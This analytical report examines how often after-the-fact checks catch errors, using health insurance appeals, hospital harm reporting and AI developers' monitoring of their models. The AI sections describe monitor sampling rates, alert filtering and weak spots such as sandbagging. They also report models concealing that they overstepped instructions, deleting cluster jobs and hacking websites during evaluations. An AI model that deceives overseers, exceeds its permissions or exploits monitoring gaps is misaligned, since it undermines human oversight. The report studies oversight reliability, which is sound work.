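# How often later safety checks are triggered in practice

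## Later checks and how safety arguments count on them

A later check is any safeguard that acts after a person or machine has proposed or made a decision. Examples include appeals against refused insurance claims, tax audits, hospital injury reports, and engineers' reviews of what an AI agent has done. Organisations rely on later checks because some first decisions are wrong, and because fixing errors afterwards often costs less than preventing all of them.

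A later check can repair an error only if something brings the error to it. A tribunal that judged every appeal perfectly would not help people who never appealed, and even the most careful investigator cannot look into an incident that nobody noticed. An argument that a system is safe therefore needs to address both how well a check handles cases and how often the right cases reach it.

### Safety cases and defence in depth

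Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how these arguments work. Each claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence, such as a measurement or an experiment, supports the lowest claims, and these support higher claims, up to one top claim about the whole system.

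Their example of a fire hazard shows when later checks are needed. A designer first tries to remove fuel and sources of ignition. If that is not enough, the designer adds a fire suppression system, which creates a new hazard because it may fail. The safety case now needs two claims, that a fire will set off the sprinklers and that the sprinklers can put it out. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. For example, a film of sprinklers putting out a fire doesn't show whether the smoke detector has a battery.

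Defence in depth means using several safeguards in a row, so that one can stop what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, connect it with the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Much of its appeal lies in multiplication. Suppose that each of three layers misses one error in ten, and that the layers fail independently of one another. The share of errors that gets past all three is then

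1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

Dung and Mai calculate that ten such layers reduce the chance of failure to one in ten billion if they fail independently. They also calculate that if all ten fail in exactly the same conditions, the chance stays at one in ten, so nine of the layers add nothing. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and we can only find out where by measuring.

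Besides independence, the calculation assumes that each layer's miss rate of one in ten includes the errors that never reach that layer. Suppose the third layer is a review panel that corrects 90% of the errors it sees but sees only 5% of errors. The panel then misses 95.5% of errors, and the product becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.955, or about one error in 105. A safety case based only on the errors the panel saw would put its reduction at tenfold, when the actual reduction is 4.5%.

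### What AI developers' safety arguments count on

Safety arguments for AI systems have a particular reason to rely on later checks. Classical safety engineering requires near-complete understanding of every critical component, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They prefer to put "guards" around the AI component, which are simpler systems that monitor it and that engineers can understand and verify.

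The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an official expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says developers are adopting defence in depth by combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring after deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats defence in depth as a core principle of risk management, but warns that some technical safeguards have a much better real-world record than others.

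Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed arguments of this kind. In October 2025 it described the "affirmative case" that its policy would require for models above a certain level of capability. The case would identify the most pressing risks from models that pursue misaligned goals (roughly, goals that conflict with what their developers intend) and explain how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic listed monitoring as one of the possible mitigations.

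Anthropic relies more plainly on monitoring in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its own staff were using widely. The company argues that many routes to catastrophe would involve actions that its monitors would probably detect and whose effects staff could reverse. Most of this monitoring happens after the model has acted, when another Claude model reads records of the work. One monitor covers most internal users and reads only the model's output, including its written reasoning. It reads all such output from the most common agent programs and 5% of other output that shows signs of tool use. A second monitor, which also sees the prompts, reads a quarter of the exchanges in which the model takes actions through the common programs, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and everything the first monitor has flagged. Filters then remove common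 false alarms, and researchers read about 50 records a week and escalate any that worry them.

Anthropic reports that the output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it covered. The other monitor flagged 0.3% in its early form and 1% once Anthropic let it reason in writing before judging. The filters discard about 95% of this monitor's flags.

A safety case needs a different number, the share of actual misbehaviour that triggers the monitors. Anthropic offers tests on staged misbehaviour and its best guess that this share is high for most of the risks a coding agent poses, with the exception of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. After an alarm, staff report it on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort to put into investigating. Anthropic says it did not evaluate how well those investigations catch a misaligned model or find a remedy.

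The company also argues that its monitors need not catch every bad action, because a model that attacked once would probably attack again. Suppose the model has *n* good opportunities and attacks on each with the same probability, independently. The probability of exactly one attack is highest when that probability is 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1). This is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as *n* grows. So even at the best rate for attacking exactly once, the model would more often than not attack either never or at least twice.

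That result is correct, but it includes the harmless case of no attack. When there is at least one attack, a model tuned in this way attacks a second time only about 37% to 42% of the time. The argument therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's further point that a model would be unlikely to tune itself so well. The argument is also about finding out about the model, which helps only if people can undo the damage from the first attack. Anthropic accepts this limit and claims a significant layer of defence only against threats from which it can recover.

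Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives later safeguards a numbered place in the argument. Its fifth claim is that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The company argues separately for reversible and irreversible threats. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sums up the reasoning on reversible threats: to succeed even once, a model would have to think about its plan so much that it would get caught at least once. Mowshowitz doubts this, partly because the dangerous kind of misalignment may not look distinct from the kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. In that case the alarm would sound and nobody would treat it as news. (Three researchers at METR, an independent evaluation group, assessed this part of the argument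 from the company's internal report alone: Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.)

Some of the April figures are out of date. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. A month later, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed that the public should be able to track how well developers oversee their agents' actions.

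### Five rates

These arguments tend not to distinguish the share of errors that reach a later check from the share of those errors that it corrects. In an invented example, an agency makes a million decisions in a year and gets 20,000 of them wrong. Its appeals body corrects 90% of the wrong decisions that reach it. If every error reaches the appeals body, it corrects 18,000 and 2,000 remain. If only 5% reach it, it corrects 900 of those 1,000, and 19,100 errors remain in total.

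Suppose also that 10,000 people appeal against correct decisions and lose. These are then the rates for the year in which 5% of errors reach the appeals body.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rate | Share of all decisions, right or wrong, that reach the check | 11,000 of 1,000,000, or 1.1% |
| Coverage | Share of errors for which the check exists and could be used | 20,000 of 20,000, or 100% |
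| Trigger rate | Share of covered errors that set the check off | 1,000 of 20,000, or 5% |
| Correction rate | Share of errors reaching the check that it puts right in time | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| Catch rate | Coverage × trigger rate × correction rate: the share of all errors that the check puts right | 900 of 20,000, or 4.5% |

Because the catch rate is a product, its smallest factor deserves the most attention. Making the agency's appeals body perfect would still leave 19,000 errors, while getting 10% of errors to the existing body instead of 5% would leave 18,200. The higher trigger rate would catch nine times as many additional errors as the perfect appeals body.

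A safety check catches nothing in traffic it doesn't run on, however accurate it is elsewhere. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to block answers that would help someone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

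Whether a missed error lowers the trigger rate or the correction rate depends on where the check is said to begin. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic's automatic monitor flagged both exchanges, but neither incident reached the human researchers at the end of the pipeline, probably because the later filters focused on more serious risks. If the monitor counts as the check, the errors triggered it and it failed to correct them, but if the researchers count as the check, the errors never triggered it. The catch rate is the same under either description, as long as the trigger rate and the correction rate both come from the same one.

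### What sets a check off

Checks differ most in who or what has to act before they start. Many start only when the person affected complains. For example, Anthropic reviews an account ban only if the user appeals. Complaints can provide information that the organisation may lack, since users know what they did with their accounts. But the person has to learn of the decision, suspect that it is wrong and decide that an appeal is worth the effort. Some errors have no such person to report them. For example, nobody outside a company is told when an AI agent puts a flaw into its code.

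Staff reports can catch such errors. Anthropic counts on its employees to review the model's work and notice insecure code or overstated research results. How often this check is triggered depends on whether staff recognise an error and whether they think reporting it will do any good.

An audit can examine a case without anyone having noticed a problem first. If auditors choose cases at random, the trigger rate equals the sampling rate, so when a monitor samples 0.2% of traffic, an error has a 1 in 500 chance of being selected. Auditors often choose cases that look suspicious instead, which raises the trigger rate for errors that resemble earlier ones and lowers it for new kinds of error.

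When every case is reviewed automatically, the trigger rate is 100% by design, at least for the errors the review covers. The correction rate then becomes the harder problem, because the reviewer has to find a few errors among a large amount of correct work. One response is to have a machine review the cases first and pass a selection to people, as Anthropic does with the part of its internal traffic that its monitors cover. People then see only the cases the machine flags, so the flag is what triggers their review.

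### Why a low usage rate is ambiguous

Outsiders can usually learn the usage rate and little else. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000 appeals from January to June 2026. Dividing appeals by bans for those six months gives a usage rate of about 3.5%. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the company reversed, is about 10.6%.

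These figures are consistent with very different numbers of wrong bans. If nearly everyone with a good case appealed, and the other 11 million accounts belonged to spammers and others who knew why they had lost them, there were little more than 42,000 wrong bans, and the appeals process caught almost all of them. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million wrong bans, and the process caught 3.5% of them. The true number is probably somewhere in between, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the three published figures aren't enough to determine where.

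Changes over time are also hard to interpret. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, an overturn rate of 3.3%. Half a year later, there were nearly eight times as many appeals, and the overturn rate had tripled. The company may have made more mistakes, it may have made appeals easier to file, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit errors.

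The same ambiguity affects automated monitors. In the April risk update, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview acted dishonestly about overstepping its instructions, or tried to make this harder to notice, in under 0.0002% of completions "according to our automated offline pipeline". Because the pipeline can miss behaviour intended to avoid detection, the rate it found is better read as a lower bound on the true rate than as an estimate of it.

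When a check rarely triggers, errors may be rare or the check may be missing them, and someone has to count errors independently of the check to find out which. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic learned that its models had hacked real websites during evaluations only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of past runs. The company had written in April that its offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations, so the lack of alarms there was poor evidence that the models had behaved well. The review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office included among its open questions whether the company could affirm that there had been no others.

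## Appeals against health insurance denials in the United States

American health insurers deny tens of millions of requests for treatment or payment every year, and patients and their doctors can usually appeal. In one part of the market, federal investigators reassessed a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone had appealed them. Their results allow separate estimates of the trigger rate and the correction rate.

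### From denial to external review

An insurer can refuse coverage before or after treatment. Some treatments need prior authorization, meaning the doctor must get the insurer's approval first. If the insurer refuses, the patient can go without the treatment, pay for it privately or appeal. The insurer can also refuse to pay a claim after the treatment, and the dispute is then about the bill.

The first step is an internal appeal, in which the insurer reconsiders its own decision. If the insurer upholds the denial, the case may go to an independent reviewer for an external appeal, also called external review. Whether this happens automatically depends on the type of insurance. People who buy a plan on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health insurance, must request external review themselves, and only certain types of claim qualify. Medicare Advantage plans are private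 alternatives to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. When one of these plans rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer.

### How often people appeal

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses figures that insurers report to the government. It reports that insurers on HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19% of those they received. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials on appeal. Patients took at least 5,881 cases on to external review, about one for every 14,500 denials. The appeal and review counts are minimums because the government withholds figures below ten, which also prevented KFF from calculating how often external appeals succeeded.

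Many of these denials gave patients little to appeal, so the 0.3% appeal rate is less alarming than it looks. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims and missing information, made up a quarter of the reasons insurers gave, while lack of medical necessity made up only 5%. If 5% of the denied claims, or 4.25 million, were denied for lack of medical necessity, and every appeal concerned one of them, the appeal rate for those claims would be about 6%, twenty times the overall rate. This estimate is generous, since patients surely appeal other denials too.

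Denials of prior authorization are more likely to leave a patient waiting for care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

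| | HealthCare.gov claims, 2024 | Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | About 85 million | 4.1 million |
| Share of denials appealed to the insurer | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that changed the decision | 34% | 80.7% |
| Share of all denials changed on appeal | 0.1% | 9.3% |
| Share of rejected appeals sent to an independent reviewer | 4% | All, automatically |

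Appeal rates also differ widely between insurers under the same federal rules. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials by Kaiser Foundation Health Plan and 19.9% of denials by CVS Health. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, which may partly explain its lower rate.

A newer federal rule made insurers publish prior authorization figures for 2025 on their own websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026) compiles the figures from 14 large insurers. In Medicare Advantage, they denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. In Medicaid managed care (private plans within the public programme for people with low incomes), they denied 14% of requests and overturned 47% of appealed denials. On HealthCare.gov, the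 figures were 18% and 43%.

The Medicare Advantage figures for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) measure different things, so the drop does not show that appeals have become harder to win. The 2024 figure covers the whole market and includes partial reversals. The 2025 figure covers standard requests at six large insurers, which KFF weighted by membership because it did not have their appeal counts.

Insurers must publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number they received, so nobody can calculate an appeal rate from the new data. An insurer that reports a success rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. The federal agency that runs Medicare proposed a rule in 2026 that would require insurers to publish the counts.

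### The inspector general's random re-review

Measuring how many denials are wrong requires reviewing the ones nobody appealed as well. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for Medicare Advantage in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The report covers 15 of the largest insurers, which enrolled nearly 80% of the people in such plans. The investigators drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that these insurers issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. Three were ineligible, which left 247.

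Experts in billing rules checked the denials against Medicare's coverage rules. Where the dispute was medical, a physician read the patient's records. If that physician thought the treatment was necessary, a panel of three physicians discussed the case, and the treatment counted as necessary only if all three agreed. The method probably missed some wrongful denials, because faulting a denial on medical grounds required more physicians than confirming one.

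The reviewers estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). In one case, a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome needed a walker costing about $112. The insurer refused because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare has no such restriction. Those denials were wrongful in the sense that original Medicare would probably have approved the requests. It is less clear whether the insurers broke the rules, because federal guidance did not specify when they could add their own clinical criteria.

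Wrongful denials that insurers reversed within three months made up 2.8% of all denials (confidence interval 1.4% to 5.7%). Across the 12,273 eligible denials issued that week, this scales up to 343 reversals out of 1,631 wrongful denials, or 21%.

The inspector general published no confidence interval for that share, but the published figures are detailed enough to construct a rough one. The sample contained 30 wrongful denials, and the insurers had reversed nine of them. The investigators sampled insurers in three groups, and only one way of dividing the 30 cases among those groups fits both the published totals and intervals.

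| Insurers, by number of prior authorization denials | Eligible denials in the sample | Wrongful | Put right within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest | 50 | 7 | 0 |
| Four medium-sized | 77 | 11 | 4 |
| Nine smallest | 120 | 12 | 5 |

Weighting each group by its share of all denials gives 21% again, with an approximate 95% interval from 10% to 39%. The simple proportion, nine out of 30, is higher because the investigators sampled the smaller insurers more heavily, and all the reversals came from those insurers. That pattern could be due to chance, since if every insurer reversed 30% of its wrongful denials, a sample of seven would include no reversals about 8% of the time.

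In the inspector general's case descriptions, patients or their doctors appealed seven of the 30 wrongful denials, and the insurers reversed all seven. The insurers reversed two more after less formal contact, one after an inquiry from the provider and the other after a conversation between doctors. Nobody had successfully challenged the other 21 by the time the investigators asked for the files. Evidently nobody had appealed them, since the insurers had reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that was appealed.

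Every patient could appeal, so coverage was complete, and all seven appeals led to corrections. This is a small sample, and a true correction rate of 65% would still produce seven corrections out of seven about one time in twenty. Even so, the trigger rate was clearly the weak step.

Some of the corrections may also have come too late to be much use. An 81-year-old with cancer of the lining of the uterus needed a scan to show whether the disease had spread. The provider got the denial reversed five weeks after the original request, so the case counts as corrected. If only timely corrections counted, the catch rate would be lower than 21%.

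The study also covered denials of payment, which doctors and hospitals can dispute. About 18.1% of these denials were wrongful (confidence interval 11.7% to 26.8%), and 6.3% were both wrongful and reversed by the insurer within three months (3.0% to 12.9%). This implies that insurers reversed about 35% of the wrongful denials in that time. A higher share than for patients would make sense, because providers have claims staff and their own money at stake, but the samples are too small to establish a difference.

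Of the 26 wrongful payment denials in the sample, insurers reversed 11 after the provider disputed them and another 12 only after the inspector general asked for the files. Most of these errors were easy to recognise once someone opened the file. In one of the 12 cases, a badly programmed system treated a provider as out of network, and the insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other requests.

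Complaining did not always get a mistaken denial corrected. One insurer turned down a claim for heart surgery six times, each time overlooking an authorization it had already given. In another case, a provider resubmitted an ambulance claim six times without success. Both insurers found their mistakes after the inspector general's request. If resubmitting a claim counts as triggering the check, then the check was triggered in both cases but failed to correct the error.

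### Why appeal records overstate the catch rate

The random re-review found that appeals caught 21% of wrongful denials. Combining KFF's 2024 figures with the inspector general's error rate would give a much higher estimate. In KFF's figures, people appealed 11.5% of denials and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, which is 9.3% of all denials. The inspector general found that 13.3% of denials were wrongful, so dividing 9.3% by 13.3% would put the share caught at 70%.

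Part of the gap arises because the figures come from different years. In 2019, the year of the re-review, people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials. KFF reports that insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024, so at least 6% of all denials were overturned on appeal in 2019. Dividing 6% by 13.3% gives 45%, which is still more than double the measured rate.

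The rest of the gap comes mainly from assuming that every successful appeal corrects an error. For every 1,000 denials in 2019, people appealed 75 and insurers overturned at least 60. According to the re-review, only about 28 per 1,000 denials were both wrongful and reversed within three months, and a few of those reversals did not involve an appeal. At face value, more than half of the successful appeals concerned denials that the inspector general's reviewers would have considered correct. A likely explanation, offered by KFF, is that the first request may have lacked documents the insurer needed. If the doctor supplies them on appeal, the patient gets the treatment, even though the original denial was reasonable given the information the insurer had.

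However, new documents don't prove that the first denial was right. In the cancer case, the provider sent additional information with the appeal, but the reviewers found that the original file had already been sufficient. Somebody has to read the original file to judge whether it was sufficient, and aggregate appeal data don't include that judgement.

The re-review covered one week at 15 large insurers and stopped counting reversals after three months, while KFF's figures cover a full year and the whole market, and include partial reversals. The confidence interval around the 28 in 1,000 extends to 57, close to 60. The exact size of the overstatement is therefore uncertain, but there is good reason to expect one whenever successful appeals include cases that were won because of new evidence.

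Reading the overturn rate as an error rate is a larger mistake, because appealed denials, like appealed bans of Anthropic accounts, are not representative of the rest. If 80.7% of all denials in 2024 had been wrong, insurers would have wrongly refused about 3.3 million requests. At the rate from the 2019 re-review, the number would be about 545,000.

### Why most denials go unappealed

Many patients don't know whether they can appeal a denial outside their insurer. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Another 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they had no such right. Awareness was lowest among people with marketplace plans, at 34%, compared with 58% in Medicare. People with marketplace plans also have to request external review themselves.

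Most people never make even the first appeal to the insurer, so ignorance of external review can't be the only reason so few people use it. Only one in ten insured adults who reported a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. The process can be complicated and slow for patients and for the doctors who often have to supply the evidence. Patients may also reasonably take a denial as an expert judgement that the treatment is unnecessary, since a wrongful denial can look much like a correct one to them.

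The amount at stake may also affect whether people appeal. In the inspector general's sample, insurers wrongly refused four pieces of equipment: a hospital bed, a hydraulic lift, a wheelchair and the walker. Nobody got any of these denials reversed. By contrast, patients or doctors successfully appealed three of the seven wrongful refusals of care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility, where a stay can cost thousands of dollars. These numbers are tiny, but original Medicare has a similar pattern. In 2022, people appealed only 1.5% of its denials for certain medical equipment, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. They appealed 19.6% of its denials for ambulance transport, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. This may mean that people with strong claims to inexpensive equipment often give up.

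Making appeals cheaper and easier might bring in more of these cases. KFF mentions AI tools that help patients and providers contest denials. Such tools could raise the share of denials that are appealed without any change in the law, but they could also bring in many weak appeals and leave reviewers less time for each.

### What automatic forwarding changes

When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an internal appeal, it must forward the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does not ask. By design, this second check is triggered for 100% of the appeals that fail at the first. On HealthCare.gov, where patients have to request the second review, the rate is about 4%.

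Automatic forwarding may also affect insurers' own reviews. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested insurers review their denials more carefully when they know an independent body will see any they uphold. This could help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturn 67% of appealed denials, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on HealthCare.gov, neither of which has automatic forwarding. Centene, a large insurer, overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 54% on HealthCare.gov.

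The evidence that automatic forwarding leads insurers to overturn more appealed denials is weak. Patients and services differ between the three programmes, and overturn rates vary as much among insurers within a single programme as they do between programmes. Kaiser overturned only 40% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, which has automatic forwarding, while UnitedHealth Group overturned 81% in Medicaid managed care, which does not. A convincing test would compare the same insurers' overturn rates before and after a programme introduced forwarding.

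Forwarding upheld denials to external review also doesn't help people who never make a first appeal. In 2024, roughly 91,000 Medicare Advantage denials, or 2.2% of the total, were upheld on internal appeal, while 88.5% were never appealed. If every upheld HealthCare.gov denial had gone to external review that year, independent reviewers would have received about 166,000 cases instead of about 6,000, which is still less than 1% of denials.

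Someone other than the patient would have to start the check to catch the remaining errors. Medicare's auditors already examine a sample of each audited insurer's denials every year. However, the HHS Office of Inspector General points out that they do not calculate a rate of inappropriate denials from these samples, so the audits do not measure how common these errors are.

### Lawsuits over algorithmic denials

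The low appeal rate is central to two lawsuits over nH Predict, a program that predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with earlier ones in a database. The plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth and Humana, the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, used its predictions to cut off care that patients still needed. The first suit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died.

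Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also traces the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" to the complaint's allegation that insurers reversed about 90% of these denials when patients appealed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the complaint against Humana gives the same two figures, and the plaintiffs argue that the company kept using a flawed model because it knew how few people would appeal.

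Even if both figures are accurate, the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, not the share of all denials that were wrong. The alleged appeal rate is also far below the 11.5% that KFF found for Medicare Advantage prior authorization overall. No court has yet ruled on whether either figure is accurate.

Both insurers deny the central accusation. UnitedHealth maintains that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. Humana called the claims false when it asked the court to dismiss the case, according to McKnight's, a publication for the long-term care industry. Humana also argued that patients must complete a four-step administrative appeal process before they can sue. If courts generally accepted that argument, patients who did not appeal would usually be unable to sue, so a low rate of appeals would also keep the rate of court review low.

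The judges have so far ruled on which claims can proceed and what evidence the insurers must produce. In Minnesota, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims against UnitedHealth but allowed claims for breach of contract to continue. Those claims rest on the company's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool, but it does not have to produce the source code and data. The court put off deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

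The same order cites an investigation by Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the services of naviHealth, the subsidiary behind the program. The finding doesn't establish how many of the additional denials were wrong. The inspector general's re-review doesn't establish this either, because its sample comes from the first week of June 2019 and UnitedHealth says it did not use nH Predict until 1 July.

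Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings in Kentucky allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of contract to proceed in August 2025. Neither case has reached the stage at which a judge decides whether the plaintiffs can represent all affected patients. The Kentucky court's *Order* (2026) from July records that both sides asked to change the timetable after the plaintiffs said they needed more time. A separate suit accuses Cigna, another large insurer, of using a system that let its doctors reject claims in batches, at about one claim a second.

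The UnitedHealth case has the clearer schedule. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027, four years after the suit began. In August, UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from altering rates that a regulator has approved (*Defendants’ Motion to Amend*, 2026). The court agreed on 1 September and asked both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines, so the trial may be delayed further.

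## Reporting of patient harm in American hospitals

A hospital incident report usually comes too late to help the patient it describes, whereas winning an appeal against an insurance denial can still get the patient the treatment. The report's main purpose is to prevent the same thing from happening to someone else. For that to work, staff have to record the harm, someone has to investigate it, and the hospital has to change something. The health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which also re-reviewed the insurance denials, has traced two national samples of harm events through these steps, one from October 2008 and one from October 2018.

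### From incident report to change

Federal rules require hospitals that treat Medicare patients to "track medical errors and adverse patient events, analyze their causes" and take preventive action. Hospitals rely heavily on incident reports to do this. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reproduces one such report, in which a patient at high risk of falling got up alone and fell in the bathroom. Staff logged the fall about five minutes later, told the physician, and updated the patient's care plan.

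A report of patient harm normally goes to patient safety staff, such as a risk manager, who decide whether to investigate. An investigation can be a quick informal review or a root-cause analysis, a structured search for the errors that led to the event. Safety staff also review reports in batches for trends. If they find a fault in how the hospital works, rather than a one-off error, the hospital is supposed to change its policies or practices.

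In the 2008 sample, staff entered 11 of the 40 recorded events in specialised departmental systems that the central safety staff could not see straight away. In one case, the safety staff learned of a pressure ulcer only from an end-of-month summary.

The organisations that accredit hospitals could check whether reports are coming in, but they told HHS OIG that they look mainly at how hospitals use the information and seldom examine the reporting system itself unless they have seen signs of a problem.

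### Finding harm that nobody reported

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) used a random sample of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Nurses searched the patients' medical records for "triggers", clues to possible harm such as a note about a fall. Physicians then read the records the nurses had flagged and those of every patient readmitted within 30 days.

The physicians found 299 harm events and estimated that a quarter of patients had suffered at least one. About half of these patients had an adverse event, meaning harm that prolonged their stay, required life-saving treatment, caused permanent injury or contributed to death. The others had temporary harm that needed treatment. The count is probably a little low, since reviewers can find only harm that left a trace in the records.

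The physicians judged 43% of the harm events preventable and most of the rest unavoidable, for example when a patient has an allergic reaction that nobody could have expected. Harm events therefore include cases where nobody made an error, whereas the insurance re-review counted only wrong decisions.

### What hospitals did about the 299 events

HHS OIG then asked the hospitals how they had handled each event and received answers on 266. It published the results in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. An event counted as captured if it appeared in the hospital's incident reporting system or another surveillance system. Otherwise it counted as missed, even if staff had known about the harm and treated it.

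According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49% of the patient harm events, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. They captured the other 94 events, or 35%. HHS OIG had enough information to determine what happened next for only 48 of those. Hospitals investigated 17 of the 48, and 11 of those investigations led to changes, such as staff training or closer monitoring.

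| | Discharged October 2008 | Discharged October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Captured events with known follow-up | 40 | 48 |
| Investigated, as a share of those | 28 (70%) | 17 (35%) |
| Led to a change, as a share of those | 5 (13%) | 11 (23%) |
| Estimated share of all harm events that led to a change | 2% | 8% |

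Multiplying the steps for 2018 gives the estimate in the last row:

94/266 × 17/48 × 11/17 ≈ 8%.

This calculation assumes that the 48 events with enough information resemble the other 46 captured events. The share would be 4% if none of the other 46 led to a change and 21% if all did. The calculation also counts the unclear events as missed. If hospitals had captured all of them and followed them up at the same rate, the share would be about 12%.

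Even if the assumption holds, the counts are small. Treating the events as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 5% to 14%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 94 captured events came from only 61 patients, and events in the same patient or hospital probably had similar follow-up.

Not every harm event calls for a change. If every change followed a preventable event, hospitals acted on about 19% of preventable events. Hospitals can also learn about a common harm from a fraction of the cases, and three of the five changes in the 2008 sample came from reviews that covered several events. However, HHS OIG did not measure whether the changes prevented harm, so the share of events that led to an effective change may be lower than 8%.

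Hospitals were about equally weak at capturing harm events and at investigating them. If they had captured every event and followed up at the same rate as before, 23% of harm events would have led to a change. Investigating every event they did capture would also have given 23%, if the extra investigations had led to changes as often as the existing ones. They probably wouldn't have, because administrators in the earlier study said they chose the events they expected to learn most from.

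### Whether capture has improved

In its 2012 study, HHS OIG found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events. A later study put the figure at 49%, which suggests that hospitals have become better at capturing harm. But the drop exaggerates the improvement, because the later study classed another 16% of events as "unclear". The share that hospitals demonstrably captured rose from 14% to 35%.

The two studies defined capture slightly differently. For the 2008 events, HHS OIG asked whether an incident reporting system had captured the harm, including specialised systems such as infection logs. The later study explicitly included other surveillance systems too. Its captured events were most often found through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%). Many hospitals already reviewed records at the time of the earlier study, but administrators described these reviews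 as a separate source of information that they combined with incident reports.

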